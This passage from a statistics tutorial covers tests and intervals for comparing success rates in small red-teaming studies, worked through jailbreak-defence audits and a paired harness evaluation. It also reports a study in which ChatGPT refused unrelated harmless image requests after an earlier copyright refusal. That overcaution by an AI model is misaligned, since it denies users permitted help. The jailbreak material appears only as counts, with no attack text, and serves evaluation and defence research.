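Barnard accepted this argument in 1949, but many statisticians still do not. The card game shows why the total matters, but it does not show that a 5% test should reject only 1.6% of the time. Yates blamed this low rate on fixed significance levels. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the probability of at least eight heads is 5.5% and the probability of at least nine is 1.1%, so a one-sided 5% test rejects a fair coin only 1.1% of the time, even though it fixes no margins. His remedy was to report the actual p-value instead of asking whether it falls below 0.05. This helps a reader who weighs the evidence,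 but not a researcher who needs a rule for deciding whether to call an attack effective.

In *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015) trace the controversy to differences in how tests handle the unknown common success rate. Fixing the margins removes that rate from the calculation, and they find that this often loses virtually no information. They think that using p-values with whole-number counts does more harm, and they favour several methods, including the mid-p-value, which is less sensitive to that problem. A researcher can therefore accept Yates's case for fixing the margins without accepting such a cautious test.

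### Less conservative tests

The mid-p-value counts only half the probability of the observed table. For the invented study, the one-sided value is 0.00995 + 0.03594 = 0.046, and the two-sided value is 0.124 − 0.036 = 0.088. The test can reject slightly too often, but Lydersen notes that large violations are rare. As with one-sided bounds, researchers must choose a one-sided test in advance, because switching to one after seeing the data would turn 0.088 into 0.046.

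Unconditional tests treat only the arm sizes as fixed. A common modern form of Barnard's test ranks all possible tables by Pearson's statistic. For each success rate the two arms could share, it adds up the probabilities of all tables at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is the largest of these totals. The total is 0.089 at a shared rate of 30%, but the largest is 0.107, at a shared rate of about 3%, so the p-value is 0.107.

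That maximum arises because Barnard's test treats another table as equally extreme. If only one trial in the whole study succeeds, and it is a control trial, Pearson's statistic also happens to be exactly 3.08. Such a table is fairly likely when the common rate is 3%, but that rate would produce 13 or more successes in 40 trials less than once in a billion studies. The Berger-Boos procedure avoids such implausible rates by searching only those inside a very wide confidence interval, usually 99.99%, and adding 0.0001 to the p-value to account for the rates it excludes. This lowers the p-value to about 0.09. In one of Lydersen's examples, it lowers the p-value from 0.082 to 0.0499.

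Boschloo's test is also unconditional, but it ranks the tables by Fisher's p-value instead of Pearson's statistic. Its p-value, 0.084 here, never exceeds Fisher's, and the test still keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level.

The N−1 chi-square test, which goes back to Egon Pearson, needs only a calculator. It multiplies Karl Pearson's chi-square statistic by (N − 1)/N, where N is the total number of trials. For the invented study, this gives 3.08 × 39/40 = 3.00 and a p-value of 0.083.

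| Test | Two-sided p-value, 12 of 30 against 1 of 10 |
|---|---|
| Pearson chi-square | 0.079 |
| N−1 chi-square | 0.083 |
| Boschloo | 0.084 |
| Fisher mid-p | 0.088 |
| Barnard, ranked by Pearson's statistic | 0.107 |
| Fisher, usual two-sided rule | 0.124 |
| Fisher, doubled one-sided value | 0.164 |
| Chi-square with Yates's correction | 0.172 |

Published recommendations agree more on which tests to avoid than on which to use. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009), in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, argue that researchers should practically never use the traditional Fisher test. Unconditional tests also control the false-positive rate, and they generally have more power in small and moderate samples. They no longer require too much computing, and the mid-p-value gives similar results with little effort. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina (2007), in *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in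 Clinical Trials*, also found Fisher's test too conservative, and found the Yates correction always inferior to it.

Ian Campbell's 2007 comparison of seven two-sided tests (listed as a reference in the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/ChiExact*) instead recommended the N−1 chi-square test when the smallest expected count is at least 1, and Fisher's test with the usual two-sided rule otherwise. This policy had more power than the traditional one, which switches to Fisher's test when the smallest expected count is below 5, an arbitrary threshold. The invented study's smallest expected count is 3.25, so the traditional policy uses Fisher's test (p = 0.124) and Campbell's uses the N−1 chi-square test (p = 0.083).

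When arms of 30 and 10 trials both have a true rate of 30%, the N−1 test at the 5% level rejects in 4.5% of studies, much nearer the target than Fisher's 2.8%. At a true rate of 50%, it rejects in 5.4%, slightly above the target. Boschloo's test never exceeds 5%, so it is the better choice for researchers who need that guarantee and have the software. For most red-teaming studies, the N−1 test or the mid-p-value is good enough. Every test in the table gives a p-value above 0.05 for the invented study, so the choice does not affect its conclusion.

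### An interval for the risk difference

A p-value does not show how large an effect is. Suppose another team has 3,000 prompts in each arm and observes success rates of 40.0% with the attack and 37.8% in the control. Its Pearson p-value is about 0.08, the same as in the invented study, but the estimated effect is 2.2 percentage points instead of 30. Only the larger study comes close to ruling out a big effect. Readers can see this only if the researchers also report the difference and an interval around it.

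The textbook (Wald) interval adds the variances of the two rates. For the invented study, the estimated standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.1 × 0.9/10) = 0.130, so the 95% interval is 30 ± 25.6 points, or 4.4 to 55.6. It excludes zero, so a researcher relying on it would report a significant effect that none of the eight tests supports. The main cause of this disagreement is again the Wald formula's poor handling of the control arm.

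Robert Newcombe's interval, from 1998, replaces these standard errors with distances taken from the two Wilson intervals. Write p₁ for the attack arm's observed rate and l₁ and u₁ for its Wilson limits, and p₂, l₂ and u₂ for the same quantities in the control arm. The limits for the difference are

lower = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²).

The lower limit describes the case in which the attack rate is lower than it looks and the control rate is higher, so it uses the attack arm's lower limit and the control arm's upper one. The Wilson intervals are 24.6% to 57.7% and 1.8% to 40.4%. In percentage points, the calculation is

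lower = 30 − √(15.4² + 30.4²) = −4.1

upper = 30 + √(17.7² + 8.2²) = 49.5.

The attack may therefore raise the success rate by as much as 50 points, leave it unchanged, or lower it slightly. The data suggest an effect but don't establish one. Most of the interval's width below 30 points comes from the control arm, which had 10 trials.

The Agresti-Caffo interval, which is even simpler, adds one success and one failure to each arm and then applies the Wald formula, giving −3.1 to 51.1 points. Both intervals include zero, which is consistent with the p-values, but an interval and a test based on different approximations can disagree in a close case.

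Bowyer and colleagues compared intervals for the difference between two independent models, using the same kind of simulation they used for single rates. In small samples, the Wald interval contained the true difference far less often than its nominal level. They acknowledged that Newcombe's interval is better but objected that it is harder to implement and missing from standard software libraries. This objection is weak for a single study, since anyone can calculate Newcombe's interval by hand from two Wilson intervals.

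The odds are the number of successes per failure. In the invented study, they are 12/18 in the attack arm and 1/9 in the control arm, so the odds ratio is 6. Bowyer and colleagues also tested an interval for the odds ratio, built by inverting Fisher's test, which means keeping every odds ratio that the test would not reject. This interval is guaranteed to reach its nominal coverage, but they found it overly conservative, especially in small samples. For the invented study, inverting one-sided tests at the 2.5% level gives a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 284. The upper limit is so high because the data barely rule out a control rate close to zero.

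Bowyer and colleagues explain this caution in Bayesian terms, citing a result that Patricia Altham proved in 1969. Fisher's one-sided p-value equals the posterior probability that the attack does not raise the success rate, under a prior tilted against the attack. This prior in effect adds one imaginary success to the control arm and one imaginary failure to the attack arm. For the invented study, the p-value and this posterior probability are both 0.082. With uniform priors, which add one success and one failure to each arm, the posterior probability is 0.048, so the probability that the attack raises the success rate is about 95%.

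Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals with uniform priors for both the difference and the odds ratio, because these intervals had excellent coverage at every sample size in their simulation. As with single rates, the simulation's choice of true rates favours these intervals. The prior matters more here than in a large study, because the control arm has only one success and the prior in effect adds another.

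### Overlapping intervals

Two rates can differ significantly even when their separate 95% confidence intervals overlap. Readers often take an overlap to mean that there is no significant difference, a mistake Nathaniel Schenker and Jane Gentleman analysed in 2001. Suppose both rates have the same standard error, s. Their intervals overlap until the rates are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92s apart. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × s rather than 2s, and the difference is significant at 1.96 × √2 = 2.77s. Requiring the intervals not to overlap therefore amounts to testing at a level of about 0.006 instead of 0.05.

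Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited defences in *Breaking the Assumptions* by running 100 jailbreak prompts on six open-weight models, first without a defence and then with several different ones. Their study therefore compares undefended and defended models, not an attack and a control. One of the defences, SmoothLLM, runs several randomly altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote. With SmoothLLM, successful attacks on Phi-4 rose from 24 in 100 to 38 in 100.

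The Wilson intervals are 16.7% to 33.2% without the defence and 29.1% to 47.8% with it, so they overlap by about four points. But Pearson's statistic is 4.58, with a p-value of 0.032, and Newcombe's interval for the increase is 1.2 to 26.2 points. If the trials were independent, as both methods assume, these results would be moderate evidence that the defence made the model less safe.

An overlap does not show that the rates differ, either. In Cisco's comparison, the counts were apparently 50 of 50 for DeepSeek R1 and 48 of 50 for Llama 3.1. If the two sets of prompts were independent, Newcombe's interval for the difference would run from −3.7 to 13.5 percentage points, and Fisher's p-value would be 0.49. That comparison gives no good reason to rank one model above the other.

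### Chi-square tests in a published audit

Pratap and colleagues compared defended and undefended models using the Pearson test without a continuity correction. They scored each conversation as jailbroken or not, put the counts in a two-by-two table, and reported the change in percentage points beside the p-value, which alone does not show whether a defence raised or lowered the success rate. With a defence called Self-Denoised Smoothing, the success rate on the model Granite 4.1 fell from 56% to 28% (χ² = 16.09, p < 0.001), while the rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36% (χ² = 3.43, p = 0.064).

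The published statistic for the Granite result can be reproduced from 28 successes in 100, so the test seems to treat all 100 defended conversations as complete. But 43 of the 600 conversations in that part of the audit ended in technical errors, and the paper calculates its rates from the completed ones. The Granite effect is too large for a few missing conversations to matter much, but they could change a result near the threshold.

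With 100 conversations in each arm, the choice of test usually makes little difference. The Yates correction raises the p-value for SmoothLLM on Phi-4 from 0.032 to 0.047. But the tests disagree more on DeepSeek-R1, where successes rose from 0 in 100 to 4 in 100 with SmoothLLM. Pearson's p-value is 0.043, the mid-p-value is 0.091 and Fisher's is 0.121. The sample is five times as large as the invented study's, but the expected number of successes is only 2 in each arm. As Yates pointed out, disagreement between the tests depends mainly on the smallest expected count, not on the total number of trials.

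Pratap and colleagues did not adjust for testing many combinations of models and defences, which makes an isolated p-value of 0.03 less convincing. They also state that their tests treat the prompts as independent, but they ran the same 100 prompts with and without SmoothLLM. The totals of 24 and 38 are not enough to tell how many prompts changed from failure to success or the reverse.

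## What changes when the same prompts are run with and without the attack?

The invented study used different requests in its two arms. Researchers can instead run every request both with and without the attack, in separate conversations so that neither run affects the other. Suppose they do this with 20 new requests, which again takes 40 trials, and the model complies with 12 requests under attack and 6 in the control.

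Pairing, which runs the same requests with and without the attack, prevents the attack arm from scoring higher only because it happened to get easier requests. A request that the model would grant anyway usually succeeds in both arms and cancels out of the difference.

Fisher's exact test treats the arms as independent and uses only their totals. For 12 of 20 against 6 of 20 it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.111, however the successes match up. But very different results can produce those totals:

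| Outcome for a request | 6-to-0 split | 9-to-3 split |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in both arms | 6 | 3 |
| Succeeds only with the attack | 6 | 9 |
| Succeeds only in the control | 0 | 3 |
| Fails in both arms | 8 | 5 |

### McNemar's test

A discordant pair is a prompt that succeeds in one arm and fails in the other. If b prompts succeed only with the attack and c succeed only in the control, the risk difference across N pairs is (b − c)/N, because prompts that succeed in both arms add equally to both rates. The risk difference is 6/20, or 30 percentage points, in both columns of the table.

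McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant pairs. Suppose the attack makes no difference, so that a given request succeeds with the same probability p in either arm. It then succeeds only with the attack with probability p(1 − p), and only in the control with probability (1 − p)p. These two probabilities are equal whatever the value of p, so the result holds even if some requests are much easier than others. Each discordant pair is therefore equally likely to be a success for either arm, and b follows a binomial distribution with d = b + c trials and a probability of one half.

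The exact test adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as lopsided as the observed one. If k is the smaller of b and c, the two-sided p-value is

p-value = 2 × [C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, k)] / 2^d,

or 1 if b and c are equal. For the 6-to-0 split this is 2 × 1/64 = 0.031. For the 9-to-3 split it is 2 × (1 + 12 + 66 + 220)/4096 = 0.146. A net gain of six is much less surprising in twelve coin tosses than in six.

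Pairing helped in the 6-to-0 study because every request that succeeded without the attack also succeeded with it. It did not help in the 9-to-3 study, where the outcomes in the two arms were almost unrelated. If the arms had been independent, about 12 × 6/20 = 3.6 requests would have succeeded in both, and 3 did. The results show no sign that some requests were easier than others in both arms, which is the variation pairing removes, and McNemar's p-value is even higher than Fisher's.

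The exact test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs. With d discordant pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2^d, which occurs when all of them favour the attack. This is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. If an attack succeeds on 4 of 20 requests and the control succeeds on none, the p-value is 0.125, and adding requests that fail in both arms would not change it.

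### Which version of the test to use

The exact test is cautious for the same reason as Fisher's: its possible p-values have large gaps between them. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. The asymptotic version, which is McNemar's original, compares

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. A continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it.

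Only seven splits are compatible with totals of 12 and 6 in 20 pairs. The three versions give these two-sided p-values:

| Attack only, control only | Exact | Mid-p | Asymptotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 7, 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| 8, 2 | 0.109 | 0.065 | 0.058 |
| 9, 3 | 0.146 | 0.092 | 0.083 |
| 10, 4 | 0.180 | 0.118 | 0.109 |
| 11, 5 | 0.210 | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| 12, 6 | 0.238 | 0.167 | 0.157 |

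Whether the 7-to-1 split is significant at the 5% level depends on the version of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives a medical example with the same split. Of 21 children, 2 had overly reactive airways before a stem cell transplant and 8 had them afterwards. Seven children had developed the condition and one had lost it, so the p-values are those in the table's second row. The versions can also disagree in larger studies. In the paper's other example, 16 of 161 cancer patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other, which gives an exact p-value of 0.053 and a mid-p-value of 0.035.

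Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version rejects a true null hypothesis at the 5% level. They covered 9,595 scenarios, combining 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 values of the shared success rate and five strengths of association between the paired outcomes. In each one they worked through every possible table instead of simulating. For studies of 10 to 30 pairs, the results were as follows:

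| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Mid-p | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Exact unconditional | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Asymptotic | 3.5% | 5.3% |

The exact unconditional test is the paired counterpart of Barnard's test and uses all N pairs. The average type I error rates are low partly because many scenarios have success rates near 0 or 1, where discordant pairs are rare. Across all sample sizes, the asymptotic test's type I error rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p test's rate did not exceed 5% in any scenario, although the test does not guarantee this.

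The exact test needed an average of 49 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference, while the mid-p test needed 43 and the asymptotic test 42. Fagerland and colleagues warn against using these averages to plan a study, because power depends heavily on the true rates. They recommend the mid-p or unconditional test for any study, and the asymptotic test for researchers who can accept small but frequent violations of the 5% level. They advise against ever using the exact and continuity-corrected versions.

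The tests' error rates are averages over studies with different numbers of discordant pairs. Among studies with exactly four, the asymptotic test rejects whenever all four differ in the same direction, which happens by chance one time in eight. The overall rate stays near 5% because the test rejects less often at many other numbers of discordant pairs. This is some reason to prefer the exact test for readers who think, as Yates did about Fisher's test, that a p-value should reflect how sensitive the study turned out to be. For most red-teaming studies the mid-p test is the better default, but the exact test suits researchers who must guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

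### An interval for the paired difference

The textbook interval for a paired difference uses the standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N. This is 10.2 percentage points for the 6-to-0 split and 16.0 for the 9-to-3 split, compared with 15.0 for two independent arms with the same totals. As with single rates, the formula fails at the extremes. The interval has zero width if no pair is discordant. Its limits can also fall outside the possible range, as Newcombe (1998) points out in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*.

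Newcombe's paired interval is his interval for independent arms with an added term for φ, the correlation between the arms. In the same notation, the limits are

lower = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² − 2φ(p₁ − l₁)(u₂ − p₂) + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² − 2φ(u₁ − p₁)(p₂ − l₂) + (p₂ − l₂)²).

If φ is zero, this is the interval for independent arms. A positive φ makes the interval narrower and a negative one makes it wider. To estimate φ, write a for the number of requests that succeed in both arms and e for the number that fail in both. Then

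φ = (ae − bc) / √((a + b)(c + e)(a + c)(b + e)).

When ae − bc is positive, Newcombe's method first subtracts N/2 from it, stopping at zero, so that a small sample does not overstate the correlation φ. *Paired contrasts*, a guide to software for such intervals, shows that this correction lowers φ from 0.08 to zero in the example of the 21 children.

For the 6-to-0 split, ae − bc is 48, the correction reduces it to 38, and φ is 38/89.8 = 0.42. The Wilson intervals are 38.7% to 78.1% for 12 of 20 and 14.5% to 51.9% for 6 of 20. The paired interval is 6.8 to 48.2 percentage points, while the interval for independent arms would be −0.6 to 53.8. For the 9-to-3 split, φ is −0.13 and the paired interval is −2.6 to 55.3. If the same 6 requests had been the only successes in both arms, Newcombe's interval would extend about 11 points either side of zero.

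Newcombe's interval for the 7-to-1 split is 2.7 to 51.3 points, which excludes zero, although the exact p-value is 0.070. The mid-p-value is 0.039, which agrees with the interval, and this is a practical reason to report the mid-p-value and the interval together.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons. They drew the true rates as before, but also drew a correlation between the two models from a distribution that favours positive values, since a hard question tends to be hard for both. For each question, they drew two correlated normal variables, one per model, and counted a success if a model's variable was above zero. At small sample sizes, the textbook paired interval and the bootstrap interval contained the true difference much less often than they should have.

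A Bayesian interval that models the correlation did much better. To compute it, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 combinations of two rates and a correlation from the prior, weight each by how well it predicts the four counts, and take the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the two rates. They recommend this interval but consider a simpler Bayesian interval that ignores the pairing a reasonable alternative.

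These results are evidence against the textbook interval but provide little evidence about Newcombe's, which the paired simulation did not include. In further runs where the true rates did not all follow the Bayesian method's prior, the Bayesian interval's coverage approached the nominal level at least as quickly as the textbook interval's as samples grew. When the two true rates were equal, however, the two intervals had very similar coverage. Newcombe's interval can be computed from the four counts with a calculator, so it is the easier choice for a single study.

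### Paired tests of a defence

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used paired tests in *EvoSafeHarness* to evaluate a defence for AI agents, models that act through software tools. Their method automatically searches for a harness, a layer of instructions and code around the model that can block its actions. They built one for each of 15 combinations of five models and three domains (file systems, finance and telecoms). In each combination, they ran the same 70 attack tasks with and without the harness. They reported Wilson intervals for the two success rates and an exact McNemar test for the change.

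The harness significantly reduced the success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations. For the model GLM-5 in finance, successful attacks fell from 15 to 7 of 70, a reduction that is significant only in a paired test. The Wilson intervals, 13.4% to 32.4% and 4.9% to 19.2%, overlap, and Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.10. McNemar's exact p-value is 0.039 because the harness stopped ten attacks that had succeeded without it and let through only two that had failed.

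Both exceptions were for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without a harness, two of 70 attacks on it succeeded in finance and one in telecoms. Even a harness that stopped every attack could not have produced a significant improvement in either domain, so these results don't show whether the harness works.

Li and colleagues also pooled all 1,050 pairs. The harnesses stopped 385 attacks that had succeeded without them and let through 11 that had failed without them, which gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, although the five models in each domain faced the same 70 tasks. The exact p-value is therefore unreliable, but the reduction is too large to be in doubt for this reason.

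Li and colleagues state that their intervals and tests cover uncertainty over the fixed set of tasks, but not the randomness of the search that produces each harness or the variation between runs that comes from the model or its provider. A new search could produce a better or worse harness, and the paper's experiments suggest that the difference can be large. For Kimi-K2.5 on file systems, the harness in the main results let through 18.6% of attacks (Wilson interval 11.2% to 29.2%). Another search, with the same model designing the harness but a different set-up for reviewing its designs, produced one that let through 8.6%. The interval applies to one harness, so it doesn't measure how well the search method would do if someone ran it again.

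### When only the totals are published

Many papers run the same prompts in both arms but publish only the two success rates. It is best to get the result for each prompt from the authors or their data files. Failing that, a reader can still work out the range of possible p-values. With x₁ successes in one arm and x₂ in the other, out of N prompts, the number of prompts that succeed in both is between x₁ + x₂ − N (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of x₁ and x₂. Each possible value fixes b and c, and so gives a p-value. For 12 and 6 successes in 20 pairs, the exact p-value could be from 0.031 to 0.238.

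Bowyer and colleagues suggest treating the results with and without the attack as independent when only the overall rates are available. This usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference, because shared prompt difficulty tends to make the outcomes positively correlated. It would understate the uncertainty if the correlation were negative, which could happen if an attack worked mainly on requests the model would otherwise refuse and disrupted the ones it would otherwise grant.

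In Pratap and colleagues' SmoothLLM result for Phi-4, successes on the same 100 prompts rose from 24 without the defence to 38 with it. The significance of this increase depends on how many of the original 24 successes the defence stopped. If it stopped none, 14 prompts changed from failure to success and none changed from success to failure, which gives an exact p-value of 0.0001. If it stopped all 24, 38 prompts changed to success and 24 to failure, and the p-value is about 0.10. The mid-p and asymptotic tests both give p-values below 0.05 as long as the defence stopped no more than 18 of the 24. It would have stopped about 15 if the outcomes with and without the defence were unrelated, so the increase remains significant at the 5% level unless the outcomes were negatively correlated.

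## How much does a small control arm limit the conclusion?

In the invented study, 40% of attack trials and 10% of control trials succeeded, yet none of the standard tests found the difference significant at the 5% level. Most of the doubt comes from the control arm, which had only ten trials. Write p₁ and p₀ for the true success rates in the attack and control arms, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of trials. If the arms are independent, the variance of the observed difference is

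p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀.

If the true rates are 40% and 10%, the attack arm contributes 0.0080 to the variance of the estimated difference and the control arm contributes 0.0090. Adding attack trials shrinks only the attack arm's contribution, so even an unlimited number of them would reduce the standard error only from 13.0 to 9.5 percentage points.

The control arm matters even more in Newcombe's interval, which allows for true control rates well above 10%. The control arm accounts for about four fifths of the squared distance between the observed difference and the lower limit (30.4² out of 34.1²).

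The table shows what would happen if the researchers enlarged one arm and the observed rates stayed the same. Intervals are in percentage points.

| Attack arm | Control arm | Newcombe's 95% interval | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 30 | 1 of 10 | −4.1 to 49.5 | 0.124 |
| 120 of 300 | 1 of 10 | −0.9 to 40.0 | 0.095 |
| Known to be exactly 40% | 1 of 10 | −0.4 to 38.2 | 0.059 |
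| 12 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 8.1 to 48.9 | 0.015 |

Twenty more control trials would do more to establish an effect than 270 more attack trials. Even knowing the attack rate exactly would not establish one with only ten control trials. If the true control rate were also 40%, ten control trials would produce at most one success with probability 0.0464. Results at least as unlikely in the other direction, eight or more successes, have probability 0.0123, so the two-sided p-value is 0.0587. The other p-values in the table come from Fisher's exact test.

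With so few controls, a single control response can determine whether the difference is statistically significant. If the attack arm has 12 successes in 30, Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.019 with no control successes, 0.124 with one and 0.45 with two. When the true control rate is 10%, these three outcomes occur in 35%, 39% and 19% of studies.

The better intervals can still be used when the arms are unequal. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, calculated exact coverage for many sample sizes and found that Newcombe's interval performs well with arms of 20 and 10. The Wald interval's coverage, already too low, gets worse when the arms are unequal. But none of the approximate intervals, including Newcombe's, does particularly well in small samples when both true rates are close to zero, which is common when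 a model resists an attack. At such low rates, they consider Newcombe's interval acceptable once each arm has at least 40 trials. In smaller samples, they found that Agresti and Min's exact interval does better.

### Rate ratios

The attack arm's success rate was four times the control arm's. This rate ratio sounds more impressive than a difference of 30 points, but it is much less certain. The usual interval, the Katz log interval, treats the logarithm of the ratio as normally distributed. DescTools' *Confidence Intervals for the Ratio of Binomial Proportions*, the manual page for a statistical software package, gives the limits as

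ratio × exp(±1.96σ), where σ² = (1 − p̂₁)/(n₁p̂₁) + (1 − p̂₀)/(n₀p̂₀).

Here p̂₁ and p̂₀ are the observed rates. The attack arm contributes 0.6/12 = 0.05 to σ² and the control arm contributes 0.9/1 = 0.90, or 95% of the total. The interval runs from 0.6 to 27, so the attack could have lowered the success rate or multiplied it by more than 20.

The denominators in the formula are numbers of successes. A control arm with one success in 100 trials would contribute 0.99 to σ², slightly more than an arm with one success in ten. Extra control trials therefore make the estimated ratio more precise only if some of them succeed, which may take hundreds of trials on a well-behaved model. The estimated difference becomes more precise even if none succeed, because a long run of control failures rules out high control success rates.

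Different methods also give different intervals for the ratio. The adjusted log interval, which adds half a success to each arm, runs from 0.6 to 13. Koopman's interval, which inverts a score test as Wilson's does, runs from 0.9 to 23. Fagerland and colleagues found that Koopman's almost always performs better than the other approximate intervals, although its coverage can drop below the stated level when the arms are unequal and the rates are small. The methods largely agree when the control arm has more successes. PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, a comparison of statistical packages, uses a medical data set with 36 successes in 154 in one arm and 12 in 77 in the other. The ratio is 1.5, and the same three methods give upper limits between 2.6 and 2.8.

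With no control successes, the ratio would be undefined because it divides 40% by zero, and the Katz interval could not be computed. The adjusted log method would still give an estimate of 8.6, but it depends entirely on the half success the method adds to the control arm. Koopman's interval would start at about 1.4 and have no upper limit, which fairly reflects what 12 successes in 30 against 0 in 10 can show about a ratio. For small studies, the difference in success rates and the raw counts are safer to report than the ratio.

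### A published study with ten controls

*The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) used the same arm sizes as the invented study, 30 and 10. It counted unwanted refusals by ChatGPT's web interface, not successful attacks, but the statistics are the same. In each of 30 sessions, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked property photograph and asked ChatGPT to remove the text, then to recreate the room. After ChatGPT refused both requests, DeVilling asked for four unrelated images, such as a coffee cup on a table. Ten control sessions began with the four unrelated image requests.

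ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 image requests in the triggered sessions and none of the 40 in the control sessions. The paper gives the control refusal rate a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0% to 8.8%, which treats the 40 requests as independent trials.

The assumption that requests are independent conflicts with the paper's main claim that an early refusal changes how ChatGPT treats the rest of a session. If something about a session affects all its requests, four requests in one session provide less information than four in separate sessions. In the extreme case, ChatGPT refuses either all four images in a session or none. The control arm then amounts to ten trials, and the upper limit for 0 refusals in 10 is 30.8%. The right limit is probably between 8.8% and 30.8%. The control data can't narrow this range because they include no refusals, so they can't show whether refusals cluster.

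*Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* avoided this problem. It ran every exam question three times but used the number of questions as the sample size for its intervals, since the runs repeated the same items.

DeVilling's main result holds when we count by session. ChatGPT refused all four images in 26 of 30 triggered sessions and in none of the ten controls. Fisher's p-value is about one in a million, and Newcombe's interval for the difference is 54 to 95 percentage points. Ten controls were plenty to show that refusals were much more common after the trigger.

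DeVilling gives two reasons for having so few controls. The first is a power calculation showing that even ten sessions per arm would almost certainly detect a difference between 97% and 0%. This is sound, but it concerns only whether a difference exists. The second is that pilot sessions without the trigger had shown no refusals, so ten controls would be enough to verify the baseline, and more would mean "unnecessary replication of deterministic outcomes". This assumes what the controls were supposed to check. If 5% of ordinary sessions contained a refusal, ten sessions would still include none 60% of the time, and if 20% did, ten sessions would include none 11% of the time. The pilot sessions might have strengthened the case, but DeVilling does not say how many there were when making this argument.

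The study therefore shows that the trigger greatly increases refusals, but not that the refusal rate without it is close to zero. Readers need that baseline rate to know how often ChatGPT refuses harmless image requests in ordinary use, or by what factor the trigger multiplies those refusals.

More control sessions of the same kind would not show whether the copyright refusal caused the later refusals. The control sessions had no uploaded image and no earlier exchange, so they differed from the triggered sessions in several ways. To test this, a researcher would also need sessions that begin with an ordinary photograph and a request that ChatGPT grants.

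### Dividing a fixed number of trials

Suppose the researchers can afford 40 trials in total. Write σ₁ and σ₀ for the standard deviations of a single trial's outcome in the attack and control arms, where σ² = p(1 − p). Moving a trial from one arm to the other reduces the variance of the difference unless σ₁²/n₁² and σ₀²/n₀² are already equal. The best division is therefore

n₁/n₀ = σ₁/σ₀.

The Neyman allocation divides trials between the two arms in proportion to their standard deviations. At true rates of 40% in the attack arm and 10% in the control arm, the standard deviations are 0.49 and 0.30, so 40 trials would be split into about 25 attack trials and 15 controls.

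The improvement over a 30/10 split is modest and depends on the true rates. The table gives the standard error of the difference, in percentage points, for three ways to split 40 trials.

| Attack trials, control trials | True rates 40% and 10% | Both true rates 30% | True rates 40% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 10 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 9.5 |
| 25, 15 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 10.1 |
| 20, 20 | 12.8 | 14.5 | 11.2 |

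An even split is nearly optimal in the first column and optimal in the second, where the attack has no effect. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, shows that the variance under an even split exceeds the smallest possible variance by the fraction (σ₁ − σ₀)²/(σ₁ + σ₀)². The excess is 6% at rates of 40% and 10%, is 11% whenever one standard deviation is twice the other, and can never be more than 100%.

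The Neyman formula requires the control rate, which researchers don't know before they run controls. This makes it risky to rely on the small control arm that the last column seems to favour when the model rarely misbehaves without the attack. At rates of 40% with the attack and 1% without it, the formula allocates 33 trials to the attack and 7 to the control. Suppose the researchers observe 13 successes in the 33 attack trials and none in the 7 controls. Newcombe's interval for the difference is 1.0 to 56.3 points. The lower limit is close to zero because seven failures in a row are compatible with a control rate of up to 35%. With 8 successes in 20 attack trials and none in 20 controls, the interval is 15.8 to 61.3 points, which is much stronger evidence of a sizeable effect, although the even split is less efficient by the formula.

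Using a small pilot to estimate the standard deviations can make the allocation worse. If every pilot trial in an arm has the same outcome, that arm's estimated standard deviation is zero, and the Neyman formula gives it no trials in the main study. With a true control rate of 10%, ten pilot trials in the control arm all have the same outcome 35% of the time. Yamin simulated nine experimental designs based on published field experiments. With pilots of 30 observations, the average loss of precision from this method was infinite in six of them, because the effect can't be estimated when an arm has no observations.

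Yamin's remedy is to compute a confidence interval for each arm's standard deviation and put the midpoints into the formula. The full procedure uses more cautious intervals, but the ordinary Clopper-Pearson limits illustrate the idea. Suppose a pilot finds 12 successes in 30 attack trials and none in 10 controls. The limits for the attack rate are 22.7% and 59.4%, which put its standard deviation between 0.42 and 0.50. The limits for the control rate are 0% and 30.8%, which put its standard deviation between 0 and 0.46. The midpoints, 0.46 and 0.23, would divide the next 40 trials into about 27 attacks and 13 controls, whereas the observed standard deviations would assign all 40 to attacks.

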